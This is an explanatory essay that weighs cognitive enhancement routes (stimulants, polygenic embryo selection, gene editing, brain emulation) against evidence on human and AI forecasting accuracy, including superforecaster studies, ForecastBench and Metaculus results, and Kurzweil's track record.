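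The volunteers found the best solution about half the time, and the drugs made no significant difference. The drugs did make them try harder. They spent about 29 seconds longer on each problem on methylphenidate, and about 19 seconds longer on dextroamphetamine. They also moved more items in and out of the knapsack, but each move added less value, and the final value was slightly lower than on the placebo. Bowman and colleagues think the drugs made the search more random, because the first full knapsack people tried while on them had less in common with the best one.

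People who gained more value per move than average on the placebo tended to fall below average on the drugs, while weaker performers tended to rise above it. Luck could explain why the best performers came back toward the average, but it wouldn't usually put them below it. Still, this was one experiment with 40 people and single doses at the high end of clinical practice, which is too little evidence to conclude that stimulants make clever people worse at thinking.

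A 2017 trial by Andreas Franke and colleagues found a similar pattern in chess players. Players on methylphenidate or modafinil thought longer about their moves. They did significantly better than on the placebo only after the researchers adjusted for the extra thinking time and for games lost by running out of time.

Stimulating the brain through the scalp has a mixed record. In 2015, Jared Horvath and colleagues reviewed studies of single sessions of weak direct current and found no reliable effect on thinking in healthy people. Alternating current, which is meant to reinforce the brain's own rhythms, has done better. Shrey Grover and colleagues pooled more than 100 studies of it in 2023 and found modest to moderate improvements.

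The enhancement premise requires people to become as capable as whatever drives change after a singularity. Even if methylphenidate's effect were permanent and applied to every kind of reasoning, an average person who took it would still be less capable than two-fifths of the people who didn't. Much of the drug's benefit seems to come from persistence, which computers already have.

### Choosing among embryos

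Genes act for a lifetime, and parents who use in vitro fertilization (IVF) can already choose among their embryos by predicted intelligence. In December 2026, CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* described Nucleus Genomics, a company that sells such predictions.

The prediction comes from a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants that researchers have linked to a trait. The expected gain from picking the embryo with the highest score can be worked out as follows:

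1. Let *r* be the correlation between the score and IQ. The part of IQ that the score predicts has a standard deviation of *r* × 15 points across the population.
2. Only about half of the genetic variance is among children of the same parents. The other half is between families. Halving a variance divides the standard deviation by √2, so among siblings the predicted part has a standard deviation of *r* × 15/√2.
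3. The best of *n* random draws from a bell curve is, on average, some number of standard deviations above the mean. Call this number *E*(*n*). It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten.
4. The expected gain over a randomly chosen embryo is therefore *E*(*n*) × *r* × 15/√2.

If the score explains 10 percent of the variance, *r*² is 0.10 and *r* is about 0.32. With ten embryos, the gain is 1.54 × 0.32 × 10.6, or about 5 IQ points.

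The √2 is one reason a score achieves less within a family than its accuracy in the population suggests. Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper* gives another. Part of a score's accuracy comes from its correlation with ancestry, or with parents' genes that affect the home they provide. Siblings share ancestry and parents, so this part doesn't help predict differences between them. According to *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, genetic estimates for most traits are similar within and between families, but those for behavior and cognition are often substantially lower within families. The *r* in the formula must therefore exclude any accuracy that comes from differences between families.

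Estimates of the gain have varied mainly because people assumed different values of *r*. The best-known early estimate comes from Shulman and Bostrom's *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement* (2014). They simulated ten million couples and found a gain of 11.5 points for the best of ten embryos, a figure reproduced in *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016). They assumed that selection could act on a standard deviation of 7.5 points among siblings. By the formula, that requires a score that explains half of all the variance in IQ, and no score so far explains nearly that much.

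In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019) simulated embryos from the genomes of living people and ranked them with a real genetic score that explained 4.3 percent of the variation in IQ. Choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos gave an average gain of about 3 IQ points, or 2.5 with the five embryos that a typical IVF cycle produces.

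Scores have improved since then. *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult ‘polygenic g scores’* (2025) reports one that explained 12 percent of the variance in general cognitive ability at age 25. In September 2026, Nucleus presented a model that, by the company's own evaluation, explains about 19 percent. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reports that the company projects a 14.3-point difference between the best and worst of ten embryos. The best embryo's advantage over the average is about 7.2 points, almost exactly what the formula gives.

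| Source of the score or assumption | Variance explained | Gain by the formula, best of 5 | Gain by the formula, best of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karavani and colleagues, 2019 | 4.3% | 2.6 points | 3.4 points |
| *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult ‘polygenic g scores’*, 2025 | 12% | 4.3 points | 5.7 points |
| Nucleus, 2026, in Radar Digital | 19% | 5.4 points | 7.1 points |
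| Shulman and Bostrom, 2014 (assumed) | 50% | 8.7 points | 11.5 points |

The 2025 row is probably too generous, because the 12 percent includes differences between families.

Sources disagree about how much further scores can improve. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* estimated that choosing among ten embryos could add at most 9 IQ points, assuming that common genetic variants explain a third of the variance in IQ. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* argues for a maximum of 6 points, because a large study of siblings estimated that these variants explain only 14 percent of the variance within families. For comparison, one person's scores on IQ tests taken a month apart differ by about 8 points.

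The Nucleus model already exceeds the lower ceiling. That is possible if it uses rarer variants or corrects for the noise in short intelligence tests, which makes genes look less important than they are. But nobody has followed children selected as embryos to adulthood to test the predictions. An American advertising watchdog concluded in September 2026 that the company hadn't shown it could accurately identify which embryo would have the highest adult IQ, and Nucleus said it would appeal.

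Any one family also can't count on the average gain. Under favorable assumptions, including a genetic score that explains 15 percent of the variance in IQ, Karavani and colleagues calculated that the chosen child of average parents would have an expected IQ of 106, with a 95 percent range of 88 to 125. The child would have about a one in four chance of scoring below the population average. They also studied 28 large families with grown children. The child with the highest genetic score for height was the tallest in only about a quarter of these families.

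Choosing from more embryos helps surprisingly little. *How to Make Superbabies* estimates a gain of 6 IQ points from ten embryos and only 11.5 from 200. Selection can only find a child the couple might have had anyway, so even a perfect genetic predictor wouldn't take anyone beyond the human range.

Embryo selection could matter more for a whole society. If every child's expected IQ rose by 7 points, about four times as many people would score above 145, which might speed up science considerably. This fits Shulman and Bostrom's conclusion that selection alone might have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years.

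The delay is at least as serious a problem as the size of the gain. A child from an embryo chosen in December 2026 will be born in 2027 and turn 25 in 2052, seven years after Kurzweil's date for the singularity. If computing power per dollar doubles every sixteen months, as he says, it will grow more than 400,000-fold during those 25 years. For enhanced humans to be ready before superintelligent machines, the machines' builders would have to wait. Selection also can't help adults who want to forecast further ahead themselves, because it enhances only people who haven't been born yet.

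### Repeated selection and gene editing

Shulman and Bostrom thought a further technology, iterated embryo selection, could make the changes very large. A laboratory would choose the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm within about six months, cross these to make new embryos, and repeat. Ten rounds would take about five years and, at 5 points per round, add 50 points. Later rounds would probably add less, because selection reduces the genetic variation left to select from and because a score developed from ordinary people may be inaccurate for a genome unlike any of theirs.

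To avoid the effects of inbreeding, the laboratory would also need many donors or would have to use some of its selection to remove harmful recessive genes. The resulting children would be less closely related to the couple raising them. *Iterated embryo selection* identifies making eggs and sperm from embryonic stem cells as the main technical obstacle. This works in mice. Orie Hikabe, Katsuhiko Hayashi and colleagues reported in 2016 that they had grown mouse eggs from stem cells entirely in a dish, and that some of the eggs produced fertile animals.

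Gene editing would skip the search and write the desired variants directly. Suppose a variant explains 0.01 percent of the variance in IQ and half of all gene copies carry the better version. Each extra copy then adds about 0.2 points, so an editor would need about 70 such changes to add 15 points. This assumes that each variant actually affects IQ. Researchers often can't tell from genetic studies which variant affects a trait and which are neighbors that people usually inherit along with it, and changing a neighbor would have no effect.

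In 2025, Peter Visscher and colleagues modeled this kind of editing for diseases. They found that changing a handful of well-chosen variants in an embryo could greatly reduce the risk of some common illnesses, if scientists knew the causal variants and could edit them safely. Intelligence is a harder target because it depends on many variants that each have a very small effect.

Laboratories can already edit a genome in many places at once. In 2020, Cory Smith and colleagues edited more than 13,000 places in the genomes of human cells in a dish. In 2023, Ranjith Anand and colleagues described pigs with 69 edits, bred to supply organs for transplant. But Smith's edits all targeted copies of one repeated sequence, and most of the pig edits disabled copies of the same kind of virus. Raising intelligence would require many different edits, each made in the right place.

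Michael Zuccaro and colleagues reported in 2020 that cutting DNA in human embryos with CRISPR, the standard editing tool, often caused the loss of part or all of a chromosome. Newer editors that change DNA without cutting both strands should reduce this danger, but nobody has shown that they could safely make dozens of changes in an embryo.

Some proposals would edit the neurons of living adults, which would avoid waiting for a child to grow up. In mice, Jessie Davis and colleagues used viruses to carry a gene editor into the brain and changed up to 42 percent of the copies of a target DNA sequence in the cortex. Repeating this for many targets across a human brain would be much harder. Editing in adulthood might also be too late, since some of the variants probably act during brain development.

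Animals with altered genes sometimes learn better. In 1999, Joe Tsien's laboratory gave mice extra copies of the gene for part of a receptor involved in memory, and the mice did better on several learning tests. Researchers in China reported in 2019 that monkeys carrying a human gene for brain development had better short-term memory, though only a few of the animals survived to take the tests. These results show that genetic changes can improve on the abilities animals evolved, but not how far they could improve human abilities.

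### Scanning and simulating a brain

Emulation would copy a brain into a computer, where it could run faster than any living brain. Making the copy would not settle whether it is the original person.

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* distinguishes an emulation, which reproduces the causes of a brain's behavior, from a simulation, which only has to reproduce the behavior. A language model trained on your diary might imitate your style well, but it would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood memory the diary leaves out. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

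To scan a brain in enough detail to emulate it, technicians fix it chemically after death, cut it into slices tens of nanometers thick, and photograph the slices with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from one slice to the next, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. Programmers then write equations for the neurons and their connections and simulate the network. But the images show little about the molecules that determine how strongly each connection acts, so the equations also need data from living brains.

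The most successful brain emulation so far is of the fruit fly. Researchers have complete, proofread maps of the adult brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues turned one of these maps into a working model with very simple neurons. When they activated its taste neurons, the model predicted which other neurons would take part in feeding, and experiments on real flies largely confirmed the predictions. They had similar success with grooming. This is strong evidence that a wiring map carries a lot of information about what a brain does. But a forecaster has to learn, and the model can't because its connections don't change with experience.

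Mouse research is at a much earlier stage. The largest detailed map covers one cubic millimeter of visual cortex, or about 0.2 percent of the brain. It contains around 120,000 neurons and 523 million software-detected connections, but people have proofread only a small fraction of the neurons. The next projects aim for ten cubic millimeters. The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimeter, and researchers had fully proofread 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

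The cost of tracing a neuron has fallen quickly, from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At that price, tracing a mouse's 70 million or so neurons would cost $7 billion and a human's 86 billion would cost $8.6 trillion, though mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace. Images of a human brain would fill at least 2 zettabytes, or 2 billion terabytes, before compression. The latest AI methods make far fewer tracing errors, so these costs could fall much further, but emulation would then depend on AI progress, just as Kurzweil's merger does.

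Better tracing won't solve the problem of recording living brains. According to the report, nobody has simultaneously recorded more than 90 percent of an animal's neurons at the level of individual cells. The best result in mice is about a million neurons, or roughly 1 percent of the brain, and the method is too slow to catch every spike. Researchers can image fixed tissue years later, but they must record a brain's activity while it is alive, and light and electrodes reach only part of it. The report therefore recommends learning to infer what a neuron does from its structure, which nobody can yet do reliably, starting with small animals in which researchers can check the answer.

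Computing power is less of an obstacle. A simple model of a whole mouse brain needs around 100 trillion operations per second, which a single modern AI chip can provide. It also needs 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, several times what one chip holds, so the model has to run on many chips that constantly exchange data. Supercomputers have run networks nearly the size of a human brain, but these used simplified neurons and weren't based on a map of any person's brain, so they tested the hardware without reproducing anyone's mind.

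Brain emulation might eventually enhance a person much more than drugs or embryo selection could, but it is also much further from working. The report estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on it.

### What a thousandfold speedup would add

Suppose someone emulated a human brain and ran it 1,000 times faster than the original. Every day would give the emulation 1,000 days of thought, or about 2.7 years. It could read an eight-hour book in 29 seconds. If it talked to an unenhanced person, a one-second pause would feel like almost 17 minutes.

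Based on the report's figures for mouse neurons, a model of a human-sized brain running at normal speed would need between 26 and 340 quadrillion operations per second and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory. Running it 1,000 times faster would take 1,000 times as many operations per second, and the chips would have to exchange data 1,000 times faster. Moving data is already the main difficulty.

For some forecasts the extra time would be very useful. If the emulation were asked in the evening whether parliament would ratify a treaty the next day, it could spend more than a year studying every member's record and looking for mistakes in its own reasoning. But it would get only one night's news. If the result depended on a conversation that two party leaders hadn't yet had, more thinking might not help much.

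In Vinge's terms, this is only weak superhumanity, so ideas that the original person could never have understood would still be beyond the emulation.

Researchers might get past this limit by altering copies of the emulation, testing them against the original and keeping the changes that work. This would be far easier than experimenting on a living brain. It is probably the most plausible way for a human mind to become qualitatively better, but it can't begin until someone has a working emulation of a human brain.

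## Experiments on forecasting with abler minds and machine help

Nobody can yet test how well an emulation running a thousand times faster than a human would forecast. But psychologists have compared forecasters who differ in intelligence, training and effort, and more recently researchers have tested AI systems that forecast alone and people who forecast with AI.

### Scoring a forecast

Researchers usually measure accuracy with the Brier score. On November 8, 2011, a forecasting tournament opened a question on whether Bashar al-Assad would remain president of Syria through the end of January. He did, so the outcome counts as 1. A forecast of 75 percent would have scored (1 − 0.75)², or 0.0625, while 95 percent would have scored 0.0025 and 20 percent 0.64. A forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25 whatever happens.

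Even an ideal forecaster can't expect a perfect score on an uncertain question. Suppose that, given everything anyone could find out today, an event has a 70 percent chance of happening. Someone who says 70 percent will have an average squared error of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, while someone who says 100 percent will average 0.30. A superintelligence couldn't expect an error below 0.21. Greater intelligence improves a forecast only if other people have missed something in the available evidence.

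### What intelligence added

IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence services, sponsored the tournament. Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project beat four other university groups two years in a row. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, studied 743 of its volunteers, who made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events. The questions stayed open for 109 days on average.

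The volunteers averaged about 0.15, compared with about 0.27 for someone who gave every option the same probability. (These figures are half of those Mellers and colleagues report, because they add up the squared gaps for all the possible answers, which doubles the score on a yes-or-no question.) The differences between people were not just luck, since the 100 best forecasters on the first 25 questions stayed ahead of the 100 worst for the rest of the two years.

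| Factor | Correlation with accuracy | Share of the variation in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence (several tests combined) | 0.22 | 5% |
| Political knowledge | 0.22 | 5% |
| Open-mindedness | 0.10 | 1% |
| Training in probability | 0.17 | 3% |
| Working in a team | 0.30 | 9% |
| Time spent before forecasting | 0.30 | 9% |
| Updating forecasts often | 0.49 | 24% |

These shares overlap, so they can't be added up. The researchers assigned training and teams at random, so it is reasonable to say that both improved accuracy. The other figures are only correlations.

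A volunteer one standard deviation above the group's average in intelligence was typically only about a fifth of a standard deviation more accurate. The effect is probably larger in the whole population, because nearly all these volunteers were clever, and on one short reasoning test they did about as well as MIT students. But the correlation between accuracy and scores on the main intelligence test fell from 0.22 on the first 50 questions to 0.10 on the last 50, so practice may have made up for some of the difference in ability.

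Frequent updating had the strongest correlation partly because of the scoring method. The researchers averaged each person's scores on a question over time, so someone who moved from 60 to 90 percent as news came in got credit for both forecasts. This rewarded following events as well as predicting them. When Mellers and colleagues looked only at first forecasts, the benefit of updating disappeared, while the other associations remained strong.

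Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, found that a training course lasting less than an hour improved Brier scores by 6 to 11 percent over four years of tournaments. In another account of the project, *Improving the accuracy of geopolitical risk assessments*, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues credited its success to finding talented people, training them, putting them in teams, grouping the best together and combining their forecasts with better algorithms. Most of that is good organization, which doesn't require changing people's brains.

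The project put its top 2 percent of forecasters into elite teams and called them superforecasters. Forecasters who had a good year through luck should do worse the next. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers et al., 2015) reported that the superforecasters did not fall back toward the average in either of the following two years.

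Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner wrote in *Superforecasting* (2015) that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than regular forecasters looking 100 days ahead. This is good evidence that some people can forecast about three times as far ahead as others, but not that intelligence is the reason. Superforecasters scored higher than about 80 percent of the public on tests of intelligence and knowledge, but regular forecasters scored higher than about 70 percent. The superforecasters also had better teammates and worked harder. If events sped up fourfold, their 300-day range would shrink to 75 days, which is shorter than the 100 days regular forecasters manage now.

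### How accuracy falls with distance

For his earlier study, *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock collected longer-range forecasts from 284 experts over nearly two decades, some reaching five years into the future. He asked, for example, whether apartheid would end without violence and whether a coup would remove Mikhail Gorbachev. The experts often struggled to beat simple statistical rules, and specialists did little better than well-informed people from other fields. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) describes them as barely better than chimps throwing darts. Tetlock later wrote that their accuracy fell toward chance by about five years out.

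Some subjects stay predictable for longer. In 2023, Tetlock, Christopher Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. They chose two things that rarely change: national borders and which countries have nuclear weapons. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, and accuracy fell faster on borders over longer time spans. This supports the prediction premise a little, since it suggests that knowledge that helps in the short run may also slow the decline in accuracy.

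A good Brier score on a rare event can be misleading, however. If one country in 50 acquires nuclear weapons over some period, a forecaster who says 2 percent for every country will average about 0.02. That looks far better than anything in the Good Judgment tournament, even though the forecaster has no idea which country it will be. A long-range forecast shows skill only if it beats this simple estimate, which forecasters call a base rate.

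Evidence about forecasts beyond ten years is thin. Luke Muehlhauser of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy looked for it in 2019 and found that most old long-range forecasts were too vague to score and gave no probabilities. So nobody has good data on whether exceptionally able people are much better than others at forecasting 20 years ahead, and a proper test would take 20 years.

### Chess with a machine partner

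The projects Vinge recommended in 1993 included letting teams of humans and computers enter chess tournaments. Computers could already beat almost all human players, and he wanted to know whether a person using one could play better than the computer alone.

In 1998, Garry Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both could use a computer during play. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, but this time they drew 3–3. He thought the machines had canceled out his advantage in calculating tactics. In 2005, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, ahead of teams that included grandmasters. The amateurs were very good at directing their programs and comparing the results. Kasparov concluded that a weak human with a machine and a good method could beat both a strong computer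 alone and a strong human with a machine and a worse method.

That advantage faded as the programs improved. The best programs are now rated hundreds of points above the best humans, and under the standard formula a player rated 700 points lower can expect to score less than 2 percent of the points. A person who overrules such a program usually picks a worse move. In top-level correspondence chess, where players may consult programs and think for days, almost all games now end in draws.

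The draws don't quite prove that the human has become useless, because chess is probably a draw with perfect play, and even a partner who understood the game better might have nothing left to gain. But the clear advantage of human-computer teams lasted perhaps ten or fifteen years, during which the humans hardly changed and the machines improved enormously. Hutter's argument about interfaces predicts this pattern for merged humans.

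### People with AI assistants

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024) reports a randomized trial in which Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues gave 991 people six forecasting questions and an AI assistant to consult. The researchers told one group's assistant to reason like a superforecaster and another group's to be overconfident and ignore base rates. The control group had a less advanced model that didn't give numerical predictions.

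People with either of the stronger assistants were 24 to 28 percent more accurate than the control group. One question produced extreme results, and without it the superforecasting assistant improved accuracy by 41 percent and the overconfident one by 29 percent. It is surprising that bad advice helped so much. Perhaps people benefited from discussing the question, or from the facts the model supplied, but the trial didn't isolate the reason. It also didn't establish whether people with assistants did better than the assistants alone, which is the comparison that matters for merger.

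Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone compared people working with AI to people and AI working alone in a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments. The combinations did about 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses came mainly in tasks that required a decision, while tasks that required people to create something showed some gains. Combining the two usually helped when people were better than the AI at a task, but adding a person usually made the result worse when the AI was better.

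Most of these experiments used ordinary volunteers and simple ways of working together, so a well-designed partnership might do better. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) describes how people commonly accept some bad advice from AI and reject some good advice. Combinations are most likely to work when the person and the machine have different information and therefore make different mistakes.

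### AI forecasters against the best humans

Tetlock is now president of the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a continuing test called ForecastBench. About half its questions come from datasets such as share prices and counts of armed conflicts, and the rest from prediction markets and forecasting websites. On its accuracy index, as Harford explains it, someone who always says 50 percent scores 50, and someone who is certain and always right scores 100. In October 2026, superforecasters scored 68.9, the best specialized AI system 68.8, and ordinary people 62.8. General-purpose language models with no special preparation scored a little over 61.

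The Forecasting Research Institute had announced this near tie in July, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall. One of them, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on the market questions, which often concern unusual events and so depend more on judgment than on looking up data. But the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

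Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and haven't taken part since. AI systems now answer different questions, so ForecastBench has to estimate how hard the two sets are. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result, but the institute accepts that its adjustment for difficulty becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for the fall of 2026. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* also reports superforecasters' complaint that many of the questions are about weather, sports and financial data, where AI has an advantage because it can get more data, not because it has better judgment.

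The forecasting website Metaculus avoids this problem by giving its paid professional forecasters and AI bots the same questions in the same season. According to *FutureEval Spring Results*, a team of ten professionals has three days for each question, and the bots forecast in the last hour and a half without seeing the humans' answers. For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of *b*/*p*, where *b* and *p* are the probabilities that the ten best bots and the professionals gave to the actual outcome. A negative score means the professionals did better.

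The table gives the average scores published on December 1 in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). The last column converts each score into the probability the bots would have given an event that happened, if the professionals had given it 60 percent.

| Season | Bot team's average score | Bots' equivalent of the professionals' 60% |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 54% |
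| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 55% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 50% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 49% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 59% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 60% |

The last two gaps are too small to distinguish from luck. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. In September, Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported that an AI had for the first time won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, which is open to everyone. In August, de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) had noted that AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with a company that makes such systems, but a year earlier he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best humans.

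Earlier claims that AI had caught up were less reliable. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a May review of Metaculus's analyses, explains that most of these claims came from asking models about events that had already happened. A model may have seen the outcome during training or may find it in a search, even if told to ignore it. Questions about future events don't have this problem.

AI systems have therefore caught up with the best human forecasters, but they haven't moved far ahead of them, as they have in some other fields. In mathematics, they can prove theorems that no human could prove, and the best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard problems, rose from 2 percent in late 2024 to 94 percent in September 2026. Forecasting improved much more gradually, and these systems are still only about as good as a skilled amateur at predicting an election or a ceasefire. The Forecasting Research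 Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* gives a Brier score of 0.117 for a leading model from October 2024 and 0.102 for one tested a year later.

One explanation is that developers have worked harder on mathematics, where a computer can check each answer at once. Another is that forecasters are running out of useful public information. *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis (Dominus, 2026), offers some support for the second. For many ForecastBench questions, forecasters receive the current market price, which they could copy. Of 527 forecasters, 442 scored worse than the price, and none clearly beat it after Dominus allowed for the number of comparisons. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. But a market price also combines many people's knowledge, so this doesn't show that a much abler mind would find nothing more.

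### Whether a human still adds anything

A simple model shows when a weaker forecaster is worth keeping. Suppose a machine and a human both estimate next year's oil price, with errors that are independent and average out to zero. If their errors are typically the same size, averaging the two estimates halves the machine's mean squared error. If the human's errors are twice as large, a plain average has a mean squared error 25 percent higher than the machine's alone, while the best weighted average gives the human a fifth of the weight and has a mean squared error 20 percent lower. If the human's errors are ten times as large, the best weighted average gives the human about 1 percent of the weight and lowers the mean squared error by about 1 percent.

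In practice, errors aren't independent, because people and machines draw on the same news. Once the correlation between their errors reaches the ratio of the machine's typical error to the human's, the human's estimate should get no positive weight. That ratio is 0.5 when the human's errors are twice as large and 0.1 when they are ten times as large. So a human can remain useful for a while after the machine becomes better, but only with increasingly unusual knowledge. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) makes the same point about groups of AI systems, in which a weaker forecaster that makes different mistakes can add more than a stronger one that duplicates the others.

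*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports a tournament in which people and models predicted how new business ventures would do. Combining the best human's predictions with the best model's was no better than using the model alone, and no other pairing of a human and a model helped either. But the researchers combined the predictions only afterwards. If people had been able to question the model, they might have learned from it or corrected it.

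A pilot study, *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026), let people work with an AI. It reports Brier scores multiplied by 100, and lower scores are better. People alone averaged 14.7, and the AI alone averaged 5.5. The 24 people who mostly repeated the AI's answers averaged 10.4, worse than the AI alone. Nine people who made their own guess and then used the AI to check it averaged 31.7, much worse than people alone. But a few participants, whom the study calls cyborgs, matched or beat the prediction market's 3.5.

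The cyborgs are the best evidence here that a person can still improve an AI's forecast, though the study is small and people who use AI in different ways probably differ in other ways. Cognitive ability had a correlation of about 0.45 with accuracy among people who forecast alone, but made almost no difference among those who used the AI. The cyborgs stood out for intellectual humility, the willingness to accept that you may be wrong. If larger studies confirm this, making people cleverer may not be the best way to improve a partnership with a machine.

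The Metaculus results are relevant here too, because professional forecasters also use language models. If most of the ten used them in the summer, the near tie was roughly between skilled people with AI and AI alone. Humans may have a larger advantage on conditional questions, such as how a change of government would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that about a year ago AI did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions, and that experts think it is still behind the best humans.

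### Forecasts about AI itself

Almost all these questions cover periods of months, or at most a few years, in a world that ordinary humans run. The closest available test of how well people can forecast new minds is their record of forecasting AI.

The writer Benjamin Todd checked about 18 months of forecasts of AI progress, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July. Todd was more bullish than most and still predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath by the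 end of the year.

Forecasts about mathematics had the largest errors. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. AI did so less than two years later. Even in the summer of 2026, according to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year.

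A single miss like that isn't conclusive, since events with a 5 percent chance should happen one time in 20. A long run of misses in the same direction is more worrying, but the misses are not independent, because one wrong assumption about the pace of progress would cause all of them. Some forecasts did well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared a survey's median predictions for the end of 2025 with the results. The median for FrontierMath was 40 percent, and the actual score was 40.7 percent. The survey was less accurate on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the median was 62 percent and the actual score was 82 percent. Todd also notes that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on employment or economic output so far.

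In Todd's ranking, the people with the best records in forecasting geopolitics did worst and those closest to the technology did best, so the ranking doesn't follow general forecasting ability. This is some evidence that insiders can see further than outsiders. But company leaders could see unreleased models and decide how much to spend on the next ones, and neither requires greater intelligence. They also have commercial reasons to sound optimistic, and optimism would have looked like foresight in any period of fast progress.

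Forecasting may get harder over the next few years. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Most of its technical predictions held up, including chatbots that reason in writing and then become agents, but most of its political and cultural ones did not. Forecasters could make the technical predictions by extending trends in computing and performance. Nardo argues that politics, economics and culture will increasingly determine what happens with AI, and that extending trends works much less well for those.

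Even this record tests the premise only indirectly. The forecasters were mostly trying to predict systems that human researchers were building and that were less capable than the forecasters in many respects. No experiment has tested forecasters on what a merged human would have to predict, a world full of equally able minds that make plans and react to one another's forecasts.

A small version of such an experiment may already be possible. Alexander describes how the Forecasting Research Institute uses *Freeciv*, a strategy game about building civilizations, to test whether AI can predict the effects of a decision. Researchers can save a game, change one thing and play it out many times, which nobody can do with history. They could also fill the game with players as capable as the forecaster, then upgrade the players and the forecaster together and see whether the forecasts stay accurate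 for more turns or fewer.

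## Past predictions of merger, and which route is expected first

Vinge and Kurzweil have forecast human enhancement for decades, and some of their predicted dates have passed. Those forecasts are the closest thing the merger proposal has to a track record. The dates still to come also matter, because what merged humans could foresee depends on whether they arrive before or after superintelligent machines.

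### Kurzweil on implants and enhancement

Most of Kurzweil's predictions are about computers, but some are about bodies and brains. The programmer Dan Luu, who checked the records of several well-known futurists, discusses many of the older ones. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* examines another, from a 2005 talk, and Kurzweil made a later one in an interview with Fortune (2013).

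| Made | Due | Prediction | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | early 2000s | Robotic leg devices let paraplegics walk | Wrong |
| 2005 | 2010 | Computers disappear into clothing and write images directly to the retina | Mostly wrong |
| 2001 | 2011 | Medicine adds more than a year to human lifespan every year | Wrong |
| 1999 | 2019 | Cochlear implants are widely used, other neural implants less so | Right |
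| 1999 | 2029 | Implants that enhance memory and reasoning are becoming available | None yet for healthy people |
| 2013 | 2030s | Devices the size of blood cells connect the brain to the cloud | Early animal research |

The successful prediction, about cochlear implants, was also the least ambitious. Luu noted that their use was already growing slowly when Kurzweil wrote, and it continued to grow. In 2001, Kurzweil wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to lifespans every year. By Luu's figures, the gain was about 0.3 years worldwide and 0.2 in the United States. By 2016, Kurzweil had postponed the target date by 18 years, to 2029.

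Kurzweil now advises Subsense, a company that hopes to do something like the last item in the table. Oreskovic (2026) describes its plans in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*. Users would take in charged nanoparticles through the nose, and a cap containing magnetic coils would use the particles to read or stimulate neurons. So far the company has shown a cap that doesn't work and run experiments on mice. Neuralink took about eight years from its founding to its first human implant. Subsense is four years old, so at the same pace it would reach its first patient around 2030. It plans to sell to healthy consumers only after that.

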